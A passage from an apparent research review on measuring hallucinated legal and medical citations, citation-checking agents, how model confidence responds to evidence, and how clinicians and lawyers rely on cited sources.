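A human team looked up the provisions cited in a sample of answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation. In every disagreement, GPT-5.4 had missed a bad citation, so the true share of correct citations may be below 53%.

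### Commercial research tools

Commercial legal research tools search a database of real authorities before they answer, and some vendors advertised that this almost entirely prevents invented law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools on more than 200 questions: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately, and Practical Law's gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

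Magesh and colleagues' figure of 17–33% is the share of answers that contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as support. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as the share of responses with fabricated citations. But some of the answers counted relied on real cases. For example, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from the abortion case *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

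Magesh and colleagues explain why a search does not prevent such errors. Most search systems look for text similar to the question, but a close match can come from the wrong state or decade. There may also be no single document that answers the question, because judges develop a rule over many decisions. Even when the system finds a special rule, the model may follow the general one, which appeared far more often in its training data. The 30-day answer in the veterans' appeal would be an error of this kind.

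These figures are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study did not cover two newer products, Protégé from LexisNexis (January 2025) and CoCounsel from Westlaw's owner (August 2025). Vals AI, a company that tests models, compared four legal tools, including a version of CoCounsel, with lawyers on seven tasks such as summarising documents and editing contracts. None of these was case-law research, and Lexis+ AI withdrew from the sections that Vals AI reported.

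*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. There seems to be no comparable public error rate for the research tools that lawyers use now.

### An agent that looks up citations

Software might catch these errors even if models keep making them. Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used chatbots, and put errors into half of those. The other 300 are models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand in Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

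The checker is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools over many steps. It works as follows:

1. It lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt and marks each as pending.
2. It looks up a citation in CourtListener.
3. If it finds no match, it can search more widely there or on the web.
4. If it finds the case, it can open the opinion and search for the quotation or the holding.
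5. After each action it updates its list, and it stops when it has a verdict on everything or has taken 30 steps.

GPT-5 took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, although the typical excerpt contains only two citations. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with similar tools. The table shows the share of errors each model found, by type and overall. Precision is the share of a model's flags that were correct.

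| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Misquotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| All errors (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% | 27.0% |

GPT-5 found most of the errors in the excerpts (84.4% recall) but also raised many false alarms. For every 100 errors, it raised about 207 flags, 123 of them false. This low precision lowers its F1 to 55.0%.

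Opus 4.8 has the higher F1 because three-quarters of its flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A law clerk with little time might prefer it, but one who reviews every flag anyway might prefer GPT-5.

GPT-5 found far fewer of the errors without the tools (58%). But gaps in the database also caused false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of the 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find, apparently treating a missing entry as proof of invention. GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues more generally that the reference database's coverage determines a study's reported hallucination rate.

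GPT-5 would probably have done better with more steps, since more than a third of its misses occurred when it reached the 30-step limit. It often wasted steps by repeating a failed lookup. Real briefs would be harder still, because the longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. Even so, the agent found more than ten typing errors by lawyers in the original briefs, such as a misspelt party name or a wrong volume number.

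Access to the law is also unequal. Many page numbers are available only in commercial databases, and a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. People without a lawyer rarely subscribe to these databases, so they are least able to check what a chatbot tells them. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free database covers the courts of every jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions after 2001.

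### The right case but the wrong page

Missing page numbers only partly explain why models fail to notice citations to the wrong page. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. The test used about 2,000 examples from court opinions and 750 from lawyers' briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged and altered others in one of three ways: substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page.

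The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. In court opinions, they caught 74–93% of the substitutes from the same document but only 37–61% of the wrong pages. They caught more of the wrong pages in briefs (52–83%), perhaps because the claims in briefs are narrower. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages in court opinions, though it also raised the fewest false alarms.

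In one example, an opinion quotes an earlier case as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed an invented sentence to the page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 falsely described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" stating the point. A lawyer who read only the model's explanation would have been more confident in a bad citation.

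Most of the wrong-page examples include a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search could have flagged most of them. The medical audit by Zhang and colleagues uses software to check quotations in a similar way. A text search would not help with a paraphrase, and it needs an accurate copy of the page.

Three legal analysts who reviewed small samples agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time, so some of the substituted pages may support the claim, and some of the apparent misses may not be real. The test also covers only whether the page supports the claim, not whether a later court overruled the case.

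### What a flag is worth

How useful a checker is depends on how common errors are. Suppose 5% of citations point to the wrong page, or 50 in every 1,000. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 59.8% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations. At those rates, it would flag about 30 of the 50 bad citations and 124 of the 950 good ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. Of the roughly 846 citations it passed, about 20 would be bad, an error rate of 2.4%.

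Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because it was on the right topic. The table uses the same 5% assumption for two models with both prompts.

| Model and prompt | Flags per 1,000 citations | Flags that are right | Errors among citations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 154 | 19% | 2.4% |
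| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter | 222 | 16% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57 | 32% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter | 74 | 35% | 2.6% |

A lawyer who reads the 154 citations that GPT-5.4 flagged would find 30 errors, compared with about eight in 154 citations chosen at random, so the checker is useful for deciding what to read first. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because the citations it approves still have half the overall error rate. Opus 4.6 with the stricter prompt looks like a good compromise, since it finds 26 errors while flagging fewer than half as many citations.

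The 5% is an assumption rather than a measured rate. The same reasoning applies to Liu and colleagues' agents. About a quarter of the citations in their test contain an error, so a smaller share of the agents' flags would probably be correct in filings with fewer errors.

### When the decision does not address the claim

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models can tell a decision that contradicts a claim from one that does not address it. They used 85 recent decisions from New York's highest court and had a model write short claims about them, like the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation. Of the 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter mention something it does not address.

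Seven models read each decision in full and classified the claims. Gemini 3 Flash did best, classifying 97% of them correctly. This task is much easier than Verma's, because support can come from anywhere in the decision. Gemini 3 Flash also appears to have written the claims, which may have helped it.

Across the seven models, 15.4% of the claims that a decision did not address passed as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims it contradicted. The rate for unaddressed claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3. Claims that linked the decision to a relevant precedent it never mentioned were the hardest to reject.

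Some of these errors arise because a model relies on prior knowledge of the law. One claim described a case as an appeal over "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites only a section of the traffic code, without describing what the section prohibits. Most of the models used prior knowledge of the section and marked the claim as supported. The label "not found" is strictly right, but many lawyers would probably accept the claim, as physicians accepted most one-step inferences in the medical audits. Relying on prior knowledge would be dangerous, however, if the model's knowledge of the code were out of date.

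Demir and Canbaz suggest a majority vote among checkers, since only eight claims misled all seven models. But at least four were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, so a vote would be right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone. As with the Colombian vote, a panel is less useful when one member is clearly the best.

Models also have trouble rejecting a whole list of holdings. In a second version of CaseHOLD, the test of matching citations with holdings, Demir added the option "none of these" to all 5,314 questions and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of them with a similar one from another case. Six text-writing models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose a wrong holding in 38–86% of those 1,670 questions. The models ran at low reasoning settings, and higher settings might have changed the results.

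Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, was the most cautious and chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered questions. But it also answered "none of these" on 26% of the questions that included the correct holding, while every text-writing model did so on less than 8%. Wrong citations from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best text-writing model, fell by half when its answers were accepted only if they matched a probability model's and the remaining questions went to a person. The models cost less than a dollar per 1,000 questions, so the main expense would be the person's time.

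### Whether the authority licenses the claim

Even a checker with perfect scores on these tests could accept the *Casey* answer, because the case exists and the cited page may well set out the legal test the answer describes. CourtListener doesn't show whether a precedent is still good law, and Verma's test doesn't cover this.

Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore argue that the right question is whether the authority licenses the claim, a relation that they call legal warrant. A claim has warrant if the source:

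- exists
- supports the claim
- applies to the jurisdiction, court and situation
- is current on the relevant date
- has the status that the answer gives it, such as binding law

In 2021, but not in 2023, *Casey* could support the claim that the undue-burden test governed federal constitutional challenges to abortion laws. The citation and the cited text did not change, so a checker that looks only at them cannot detect the difference.

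The framework applies to every consequential claim, meaning one that might change what a user does if it were false. An evaluator labels the support for each claim as direct, inferential, partial, contradictory, silent, out of scope or unsettled. In the veterans' appeal, the rule cited for the 30-day deadline gives only partial support.

The evaluator also judges whether the system responded appropriately. Refusing to discuss appeal deadlines avoids false claims but withholds the 60-day rule from someone who needs it. If a tenant asks how long they have to file a claim over broken heating, the system should ask where they live and when they told the landlord. Lawyers may still argue that the law should change, as long as the answer presents this as an argument and discloses contrary authority.

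Taranukhin and Shwartz weight each claim by the harm an error could cause. If $w_c$ is the weight of claim $c$, and $b_c$ is 1 when the claim lacks warrant and 0 otherwise, the error is

$$E = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,b_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Suppose an answer gives a wrong deadline (weight 5), names the right form (weight 2) and provides correct background (weight 1). One of the three claims is wrong, but the weighted error is 5/8, or 62.5%. The weights are a matter of judgment, so evaluators would have to set them in advance and show how much the results depend on them.

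One objection is that lawyers disagree too often for such labels to be reliable. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that "unsettled" is one of the labels, and that a system should lose credit for presenting a disputed point as settled. This is a good answer when the experts agree that the law is unsettled, but less helpful when they disagree about whether it is. The proposal therefore also requires evaluators to publish their rate of agreement on each label.

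The more practical objection is the expert time required. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 expert hours for a first test of 250 questions, plus time to save the sources and write instructions. Three sample answers per question would produce 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and authorities, so the estimate allows about five minutes per pair. That seems quick when checking a pair can involve reading a decision and its later history, and they acknowledge that hard cases may take longer. For comparison, a Chinese legal test of 1,988 questions required more than 200 hours of professional review.

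The estimate covers only the sample answers. Each new system would produce new claims to label, which would take roughly another 40 to 80 hours at the same pace, with one answer per question. Models could propose labels, but Taranukhin and Shwartz want experts to confirm the labels for high-risk claims, because automated judges are prone to the same errors as the systems they judge.

Taranukhin and Shwartz have tried the labels only on answers they wrote themselves, so it is not yet clear whether the extra work would change anyone's view of which systems are reliable. They propose applying the labels to answers from real systems to see whether they change the rankings or reveal different faults. If they rarely do, checks that take less work would be enough for comparing systems.

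## Experiments on whether confidence follows the evidence

A panel of models may agree on a treatment while the guideline it cites recommends another, or disagree about a deadline that the cited rule states plainly. To combine the panel's answers with the cited evidence in such cases, a reader needs a rule for how much a source should change a belief. A model's confidence can help only if it changes roughly according to that rule.

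### How a rational reader updates

Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill, and 80 of them test positive. The other 900 are healthy, and 45 of them test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 10% to 80/125, or 64%, and a negative result lowers it to 20/875, or about 2%.

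Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds, where $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. For a positive result it is 80/5 = 16, so odds of 1/9 become 16/9. Evidence should raise confidence if its ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. Irrelevant text is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change confidence.

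### Supporting, contrary and irrelevant text

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o meet these conditions. The models answered questions and stated their confidence, first without any added text and then with several kinds of explanation. The table gives average confidence and accuracy for two of the six combinations of model and subject.

| Text given | GPT-4o on science: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-3.5 on school mathematics: confidence | Accuracy |
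|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 7.8% |
| Correct explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| About half of it | 94.8% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 66.6% |
| Correct explanation plus false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 94.9% | 77.7% |
| False explanation | 87.5% | 67.5% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Explanation of a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| Right answer for bad reasons | 90.2% | 88.0% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

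A correct explanation raised confidence in all six combinations, as it should. False explanations had less consistent effects. GPT-4o became less confident on the science questions, but GPT-3.5's confidence in its mathematics answers rose by 19 points while its accuracy fell to 2%. Irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence on science by 6 points, although text from an unrelated subject affected the models less.

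Bayes' rule applies to one fixed hypothesis, but Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so their results do not quite show that the models break the rule. Someone who trusts a false explanation should drop the old answer and may be very confident in the new one. GPT-3.5 may therefore have erred in mathematics by trusting the text too much, which amounts to using the wrong likelihood ratio.

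The study also varied how reliable the evidence appeared, for example by attributing it to a reputable source or an anonymous online post. Stated confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger, but accuracy was sometimes lower. Token probabilities did not rise consistently with the strength of the evidence. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are an older baseline.

Newer models can still change an answer without new evidence. In one case from the audit by Zhu and colleagues, three specialist agents running on GPT-5.2 considered whether there is a "July effect" in major cancer surgery. They first gave three different answers, one of them correct. In the next round all three chose the same wrong answer while citing the same findings as before, so their agreement was no evidence that the answer was right.

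### Medical evidence that should not be believed

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested what models do when the evidence itself is absurd. They started with 203 questions that experts had settled in Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with a treatment than with an alternative. The researchers had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports, leaving the results unchanged. The replacements were of four kinds:

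- made-up words, such as "blirbex"
- real treatments, usually for other conditions
- everyday objects, such as a bowling ball
- poisons and illegal drugs, such as mustard gas or heroin

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the 809 altered questions and could always choose "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose it more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, and poisons changed their answers only slightly more than made-up words did.

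When the reports fit into a model's input without condensing, 40–60% of answers matched the experts' original conclusion and 20–40% were "uncertain". The remaining answers did not necessarily reflect caution, because models also misread genuine trials. None of the models refused to answer. When models were given the reports, up to 80% of their responses about poisons gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one response about an HIV trial, the model simply planned to subtract the standard group's percentage from the "ladder" group's. In another, it suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material.

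Instructions to be sceptical helped only a little. Even with them, no model chose "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Mo and colleagues also tried adding warnings from another model, or having the model answer from memory before it read the reports. Both methods made the models notice the problem more often, but the models still tended to follow the reports.

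A small case study suggests how the text overrides what a model has learned. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. After an altered trial report had mentioned "toaster" about six times, the classifier consistently labelled it as a treatment. Random sentences from medical trials with "toaster" inserted did not have this effect.

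One could object that the models did what the prompt asked, since the questions concern what the given studies found. Following the reports also seems reasonable for "Blirbex", which could be a new drug, but it is much harder to defend for mustard gas. If the prior probability that a poison helps is one in 100,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises it only to about 0.016%. Error or fabrication is a much more likely explanation for such reports, and a careful reader would say so. Mo and colleagues do not say exactly when models should stop following their sources.

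A citation audit could pass such an answer, just as it could pass one that quotes an outdated guideline. The model may also be very confident, because the same document produced both the answer and the confidence. Confidence and claim support are then not independent checks. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the reports reduced the probability of "uncertain" to almost zero before the model had written anything.

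### When the needed legal authority is missing

In law, the evidence may also be absent, as in the altered CaseHOLD questions from Demir. When the correct holding is missing from one of these questions, the right answer is "none of these". The table compares all four decision models with the six text-writing models. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of "none of these" answers that were right.

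| Model | Chose a holding when the right one was missing | Answered "none" when the right one was present | "None" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision) | 30% | 26% | 55% |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 41% | 10% | 74% |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 57% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 61% | 10% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 87% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% | 72% |
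| Mistral Small | 65% | 8% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% | 76% |

Jev's caution is less useful than it looks from its first figure. The right holding was missing from 31% of all questions, from about 16% of those where Jev chose a holding, and from about 15% of those where Gemini did. Jev sent far more answerable questions to a lawyer than Gemini did, but the questions it did answer were no less likely to lack the right holding. Both models' shares would change if the right holding were missing more or less often than in the test.

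Stated confidence did not indicate that the right answer was missing. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 60% of the cases where the right one was missing, with an average confidence of 91%. Demir also cites a study in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when the input contained nothing relevant to the answer.

Agreement between models helped more. Accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, but raised unnecessary reviews, where a person has to check even though the right holding was present, from 3.0% to 12.7%. Most lawyers would probably accept roughly one extra review for each wrong citation avoided. But neither model opened the cited case, so the experiment did not test agreement combined with a source check. It also covered only one kind of missing authority and left out cases that a later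 court overruled.

### Asking in several ways about the same document

Some medical systems include evidence in the vote. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), each specialist agent accepts a diagnosis, rejects it or stays neutral, and attaches a confidence score and a quotation from the patient's notes. For example, an addiction specialist can stay neutral about a narrowed artery. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes an agent that sorts supporting and refuting passages into a report before it answers. Experiments need to compare the combination of votes and evidence with each one alone to test whether combining them helps.

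Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, made part of that comparison. Their system, CIBER, retrieves papers and asks a model about the claim in light of each one. Some prompts ask whether the claim is true or the paper supports it, and others ask whether it is false or the paper refutes it. The software repeats every prompt ten times and reverses the replies to the negative ones. One of its rules then calculates the support for the claim as

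$$W = \alpha\,p_{+} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{-}$$

where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the shares of replies that support the claim under the positive and negative wordings, and $\alpha$ is a weight. If 80% of replies to the positive wordings and 50% of the reversed replies support the claim, a weight of 0.7 gives 71%. The software calculates the same total for "refute" and "neutral" and returns the highest.

The test used 240 abstracts, half of them written by a model, about whether human activity changes the climate and whether vaccines cause autism. GPT-3.5 classified 52% of the abstracts correctly when asked once in the usual way and 67% with CIBER. GPT-4 improved from 56% to 67%. Most of the gain came from repeating and rewording the positive question, which raised accuracy to 65% and 66% without the negative prompts. The negative prompts might have helped more if the software had not sometimes misread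 replies such as "Yes, the statement is not necessarily false".

The joint method beat a single question about the same document, but Wang, Foulds and colleagues did not test repeated questions without documents. The correct label depended on what the abstract said. An abstract linking vaccines to autism counted as support for that false claim, so the test measures whether the model reads accurately, not whether it ends up with a true belief.

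### Passing beliefs through a tree of related claims

In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) check a model's claim using the same model's other beliefs as evidence. The model generates statements that follow from the claim, support it or contradict it, and may then generate further statements from those in the same way. Their software records the model's confidence in each statement and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the original claim is true.

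In one example, a model gives a confidence of only 0.1 to the true claim that a star's mass and energy determine its temperature. It gives 0.9 to a statement that follows from the claim and 0.1 to one that contradicts it. To interpret these scores, the method uses 120 examples from a set of generated biographies whose statements people had labelled true or false. Confidence was below 0.2 for 12% of true statements and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. It was at least 0.9 for 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones, a ratio of only about 2.

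With a prior of 50%, the low score alone gives the claim a 29% probability, or odds of 0.4. The method assumes that if the claim is false, each related statement is equally likely to be true or false. The statement that follows from the claim has a ratio of 0.65/0.485 = 1.34, and the contradicting one has a ratio of 0.30/0.21 = 1.43. The combined odds are 0.4 × 1.34 × 1.43 = 0.77, or a probability of 43%. Two consistent beliefs bring the estimate closer to the truth, but passing 50% would take more of them.

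With GPT-3.5, the tree had an AUROC of 79 on two sets of mostly scientific statements. The model's confidence in the statement alone scored 76 on both, and a check against 20 further samples scored 77 and 75. On biographies, the sampling check did better than the tree (83 against 81). The tree uses no retrieved documents, so Hou and colleagues did not test whether adding a source check would help. The method can correct scattered errors, but it may miss the errors of a model that learned an old guideline, because that model's outdated beliefs may be consistent with one another.

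### Testing a unanimous answer against contrary evidence

Wang, Wang and Yang ran the most direct test of a joint signal. Their system searches for texts that argue against a unanimous answer, then asks the model the question again. On MedQA, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all eight initial samples for 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. Agreement is 100% on all of these questions, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 50.

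The researchers added two signals. The first, the keep rate, is the share of the eight new answers that stay the same after the model reads the contrary texts. The second compares the explanations behind the eight original answers. For each of the 28 pairs of explanations, a small language model estimates how strongly each conclusion implies the other, and the software averages the lower of the two estimates across all pairs. The score is low when the eight samples share an answer but justify it in incompatible ways.

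| Signal on unanimous answers | MedQA | MMLU-Pro medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 50 |
| Consistency of reasons | 59 | 61 |
| Keep rate | 64 | 64 |
| Keep rate and consistency of reasons | 69 | 69 |

The combined signal outperformed each of its parts. The average token probability of the model's original responses, which requires no search, had an AUROC of 68 on the same MedQA questions. Adding it to the other two signals raised the AUROC to 73, so the contrary texts do seem to add information. Using those texts typically took 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers. Token probability alone was not a reliable substitute, because its AUROC across all MedQA questions was 40, worse than guessing.

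Bayes' rule gives the probability that an overturned answer was wrong. In a version with neutral instructions, the contrary texts overturned 12.0% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.6% of the right ones, or about 12 wrong and 23 right answers. Roughly a third of the overturned answers had therefore been wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. Among the answers that did not change, 12.4% were wrong. A clinic has good reason to refer an overturned answer to a physician, but should be only slightly more confident in an answer because it did not change.

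The method also needs a model that can resist bad evidence. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28% of its right ones. A model that accepts trials of mustard gas might change a right answer just as easily.

Wang, Wang and Yang decided which unanimous answers to give by setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee, much as conformal prediction does. With an allowed error rate of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those. Answering every unanimous question would have produced 13.4% errors, so the 15% limit is easy to meet. For a limit of 10%, the researchers needed more questions with known answers to set the threshold, and the system then answered only 22%, with 6.5% errors. All the questions were multiple choice, and the models had about 8 billion parameters. The system can pass the contrary texts to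 the clinician along with a deferred question, but the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find them useful.

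## Studies of clinicians and lawyers who see the evidence

A physician or lawyer can use a cited source to accept good advice or to catch bad advice. Several recent trials measured whether people trust a model more when its answer comes with sources, explanations or a confidence signal, and they mostly do. Fewer trials looked separately at responses to right and wrong advice, which is needed to tell whether the extra trust was appropriate.

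### Trust in answers with sources

Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, ran a randomized trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI recommendations for treating cancer. The trial compared atomic fact-checking, which links each small claim to a guideline passage, with a baseline and with more traditional ways of making AI advice transparent. The share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% at baseline to 66.5% with fact-checking.

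Cohen's d measures each display's effect as the difference between its average trust rating and the baseline average, divided by the ratings' standard deviation. It was 0.94 for fact-checking and 0.25 to 0.50 for the traditional displays. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical clinician who saw the fact-checking trusted the advice more than about 83% of clinicians did at baseline, compared with 60% to 69% for the traditional displays.

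These results combine right and wrong recommendations, but trust should rise only for the right ones. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and trust rises equally for right and wrong ones. Clinicians would then trust about 13 wrong recommendations instead of five, and one in five of the recommendations they trusted would still be wrong. The overall increase shows that fact-checking is persuasive, but not whether clinicians became better at telling good advice from bad. In most of the tests by Vladika and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, the method missed about half of the false facts, so a wrong recommendation could come with reassuring links.

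*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2025) compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that retrieves guideline text and previews it beside each reference. In the trial, 30 urologists assessed the chatbots' advice on ten cancer cases. UroBot scored 73% for correctness and 84% for whether its sources could be verified, while ChatGPT scored 50% and 35%. The urologists also trusted UroBot more, which seems justified because its advice was better. But the chatbots differed in both their answers and their displays, so the previews alone may have added little trust.

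*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools, such as literature search, image analysis and clinical calculators. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with medical images. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it found a guideline warning against adenosine for patients with asthma and switched to verapamil, the right answer. The physicians could see both the search and the change of plan.

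The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. They ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for the older GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues also found that physicians sometimes ranked a wrong answer first, which they count as over-reliance. This definition is too broad because the physicians had to rank all three answers, so when all three were wrong, a wrong answer came first even if the physician would have rejected them all. The rankings also measure only what physicians say they would adopt. With only three physicians, personal preferences may have had a large effect.

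### What physicians did with cited passages

Chanda and colleagues recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw the evidence. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts, judges whether the passages it finds are sufficient and, if they are not, searches up to two more times. For this study it used dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and the open model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician went through three steps on 16 multiple-choice questions:

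1. Answer the question alone.
2. Read CORA's answer and the passages it cites, and mark each passage as supporting the answer or not.
3. Keep or change the first answer.

The software highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a source's reputation could not affect the ratings. Physicians were instructed to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was right.

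Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance using cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often physicians who were wrong switched to CORA's right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often physicians who were right kept their answer when CORA was wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always followed CORA would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%.

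| Measure | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR: adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| RSR: kept own right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The overall rates are nearly equal, but this hides a large difference. When at least one passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no passage did, they gave it up in only two of 25. (The table includes only 17 of the 23 harmful changes. The counts imply that in the other six, CORA had given the same right answer as the physician, so these may have been slips.)

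Physicians had reason to give the passages some weight. In the disagreements in the table, they saw support in 71% of the cases where CORA was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, so perceived support was only weak evidence that CORA was right. But physicians seem to have treated it as strong evidence, since they gave up their own answer in 75% of the disagreements where they saw support and 25% of those where they didn't.

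Physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. They failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA, but gave up only 17 right answers of their own when CORA was wrong. The counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying every answer. This shows that more resistance to advice is not always better, although copying every answer would be a poor policy in a clinic because nobody would catch the model's errors.

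The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. When CORA was right, physicians' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by about 18. If they responded the same way to a less accurate system, the harm would cancel the benefit once about 47% of its answers were wrong. CORA's error rate was well below that, but the study included only questions for which its search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the full set.

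The physicians rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and those who were starting to agree with it may have read the passages more generously. The study therefore does not prove that supportive citations caused them to follow wrong advice. The 95% confidence interval for RSR is 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The difference is likely real, but its size is uncertain because the most important groups are small. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered their own answers without seeing CORA's, so it is unclear how much of the overall improvement came from the sources.

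An outdated guideline can fully support a wrong answer, so a physician could judge the citation correctly and still be misled. Chanda and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they write that no cited source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. They propose an experiment to separate the possible causes, in which right and wrong answers appear with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, or with no passages.

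### Wrong advice and persuasive explanations

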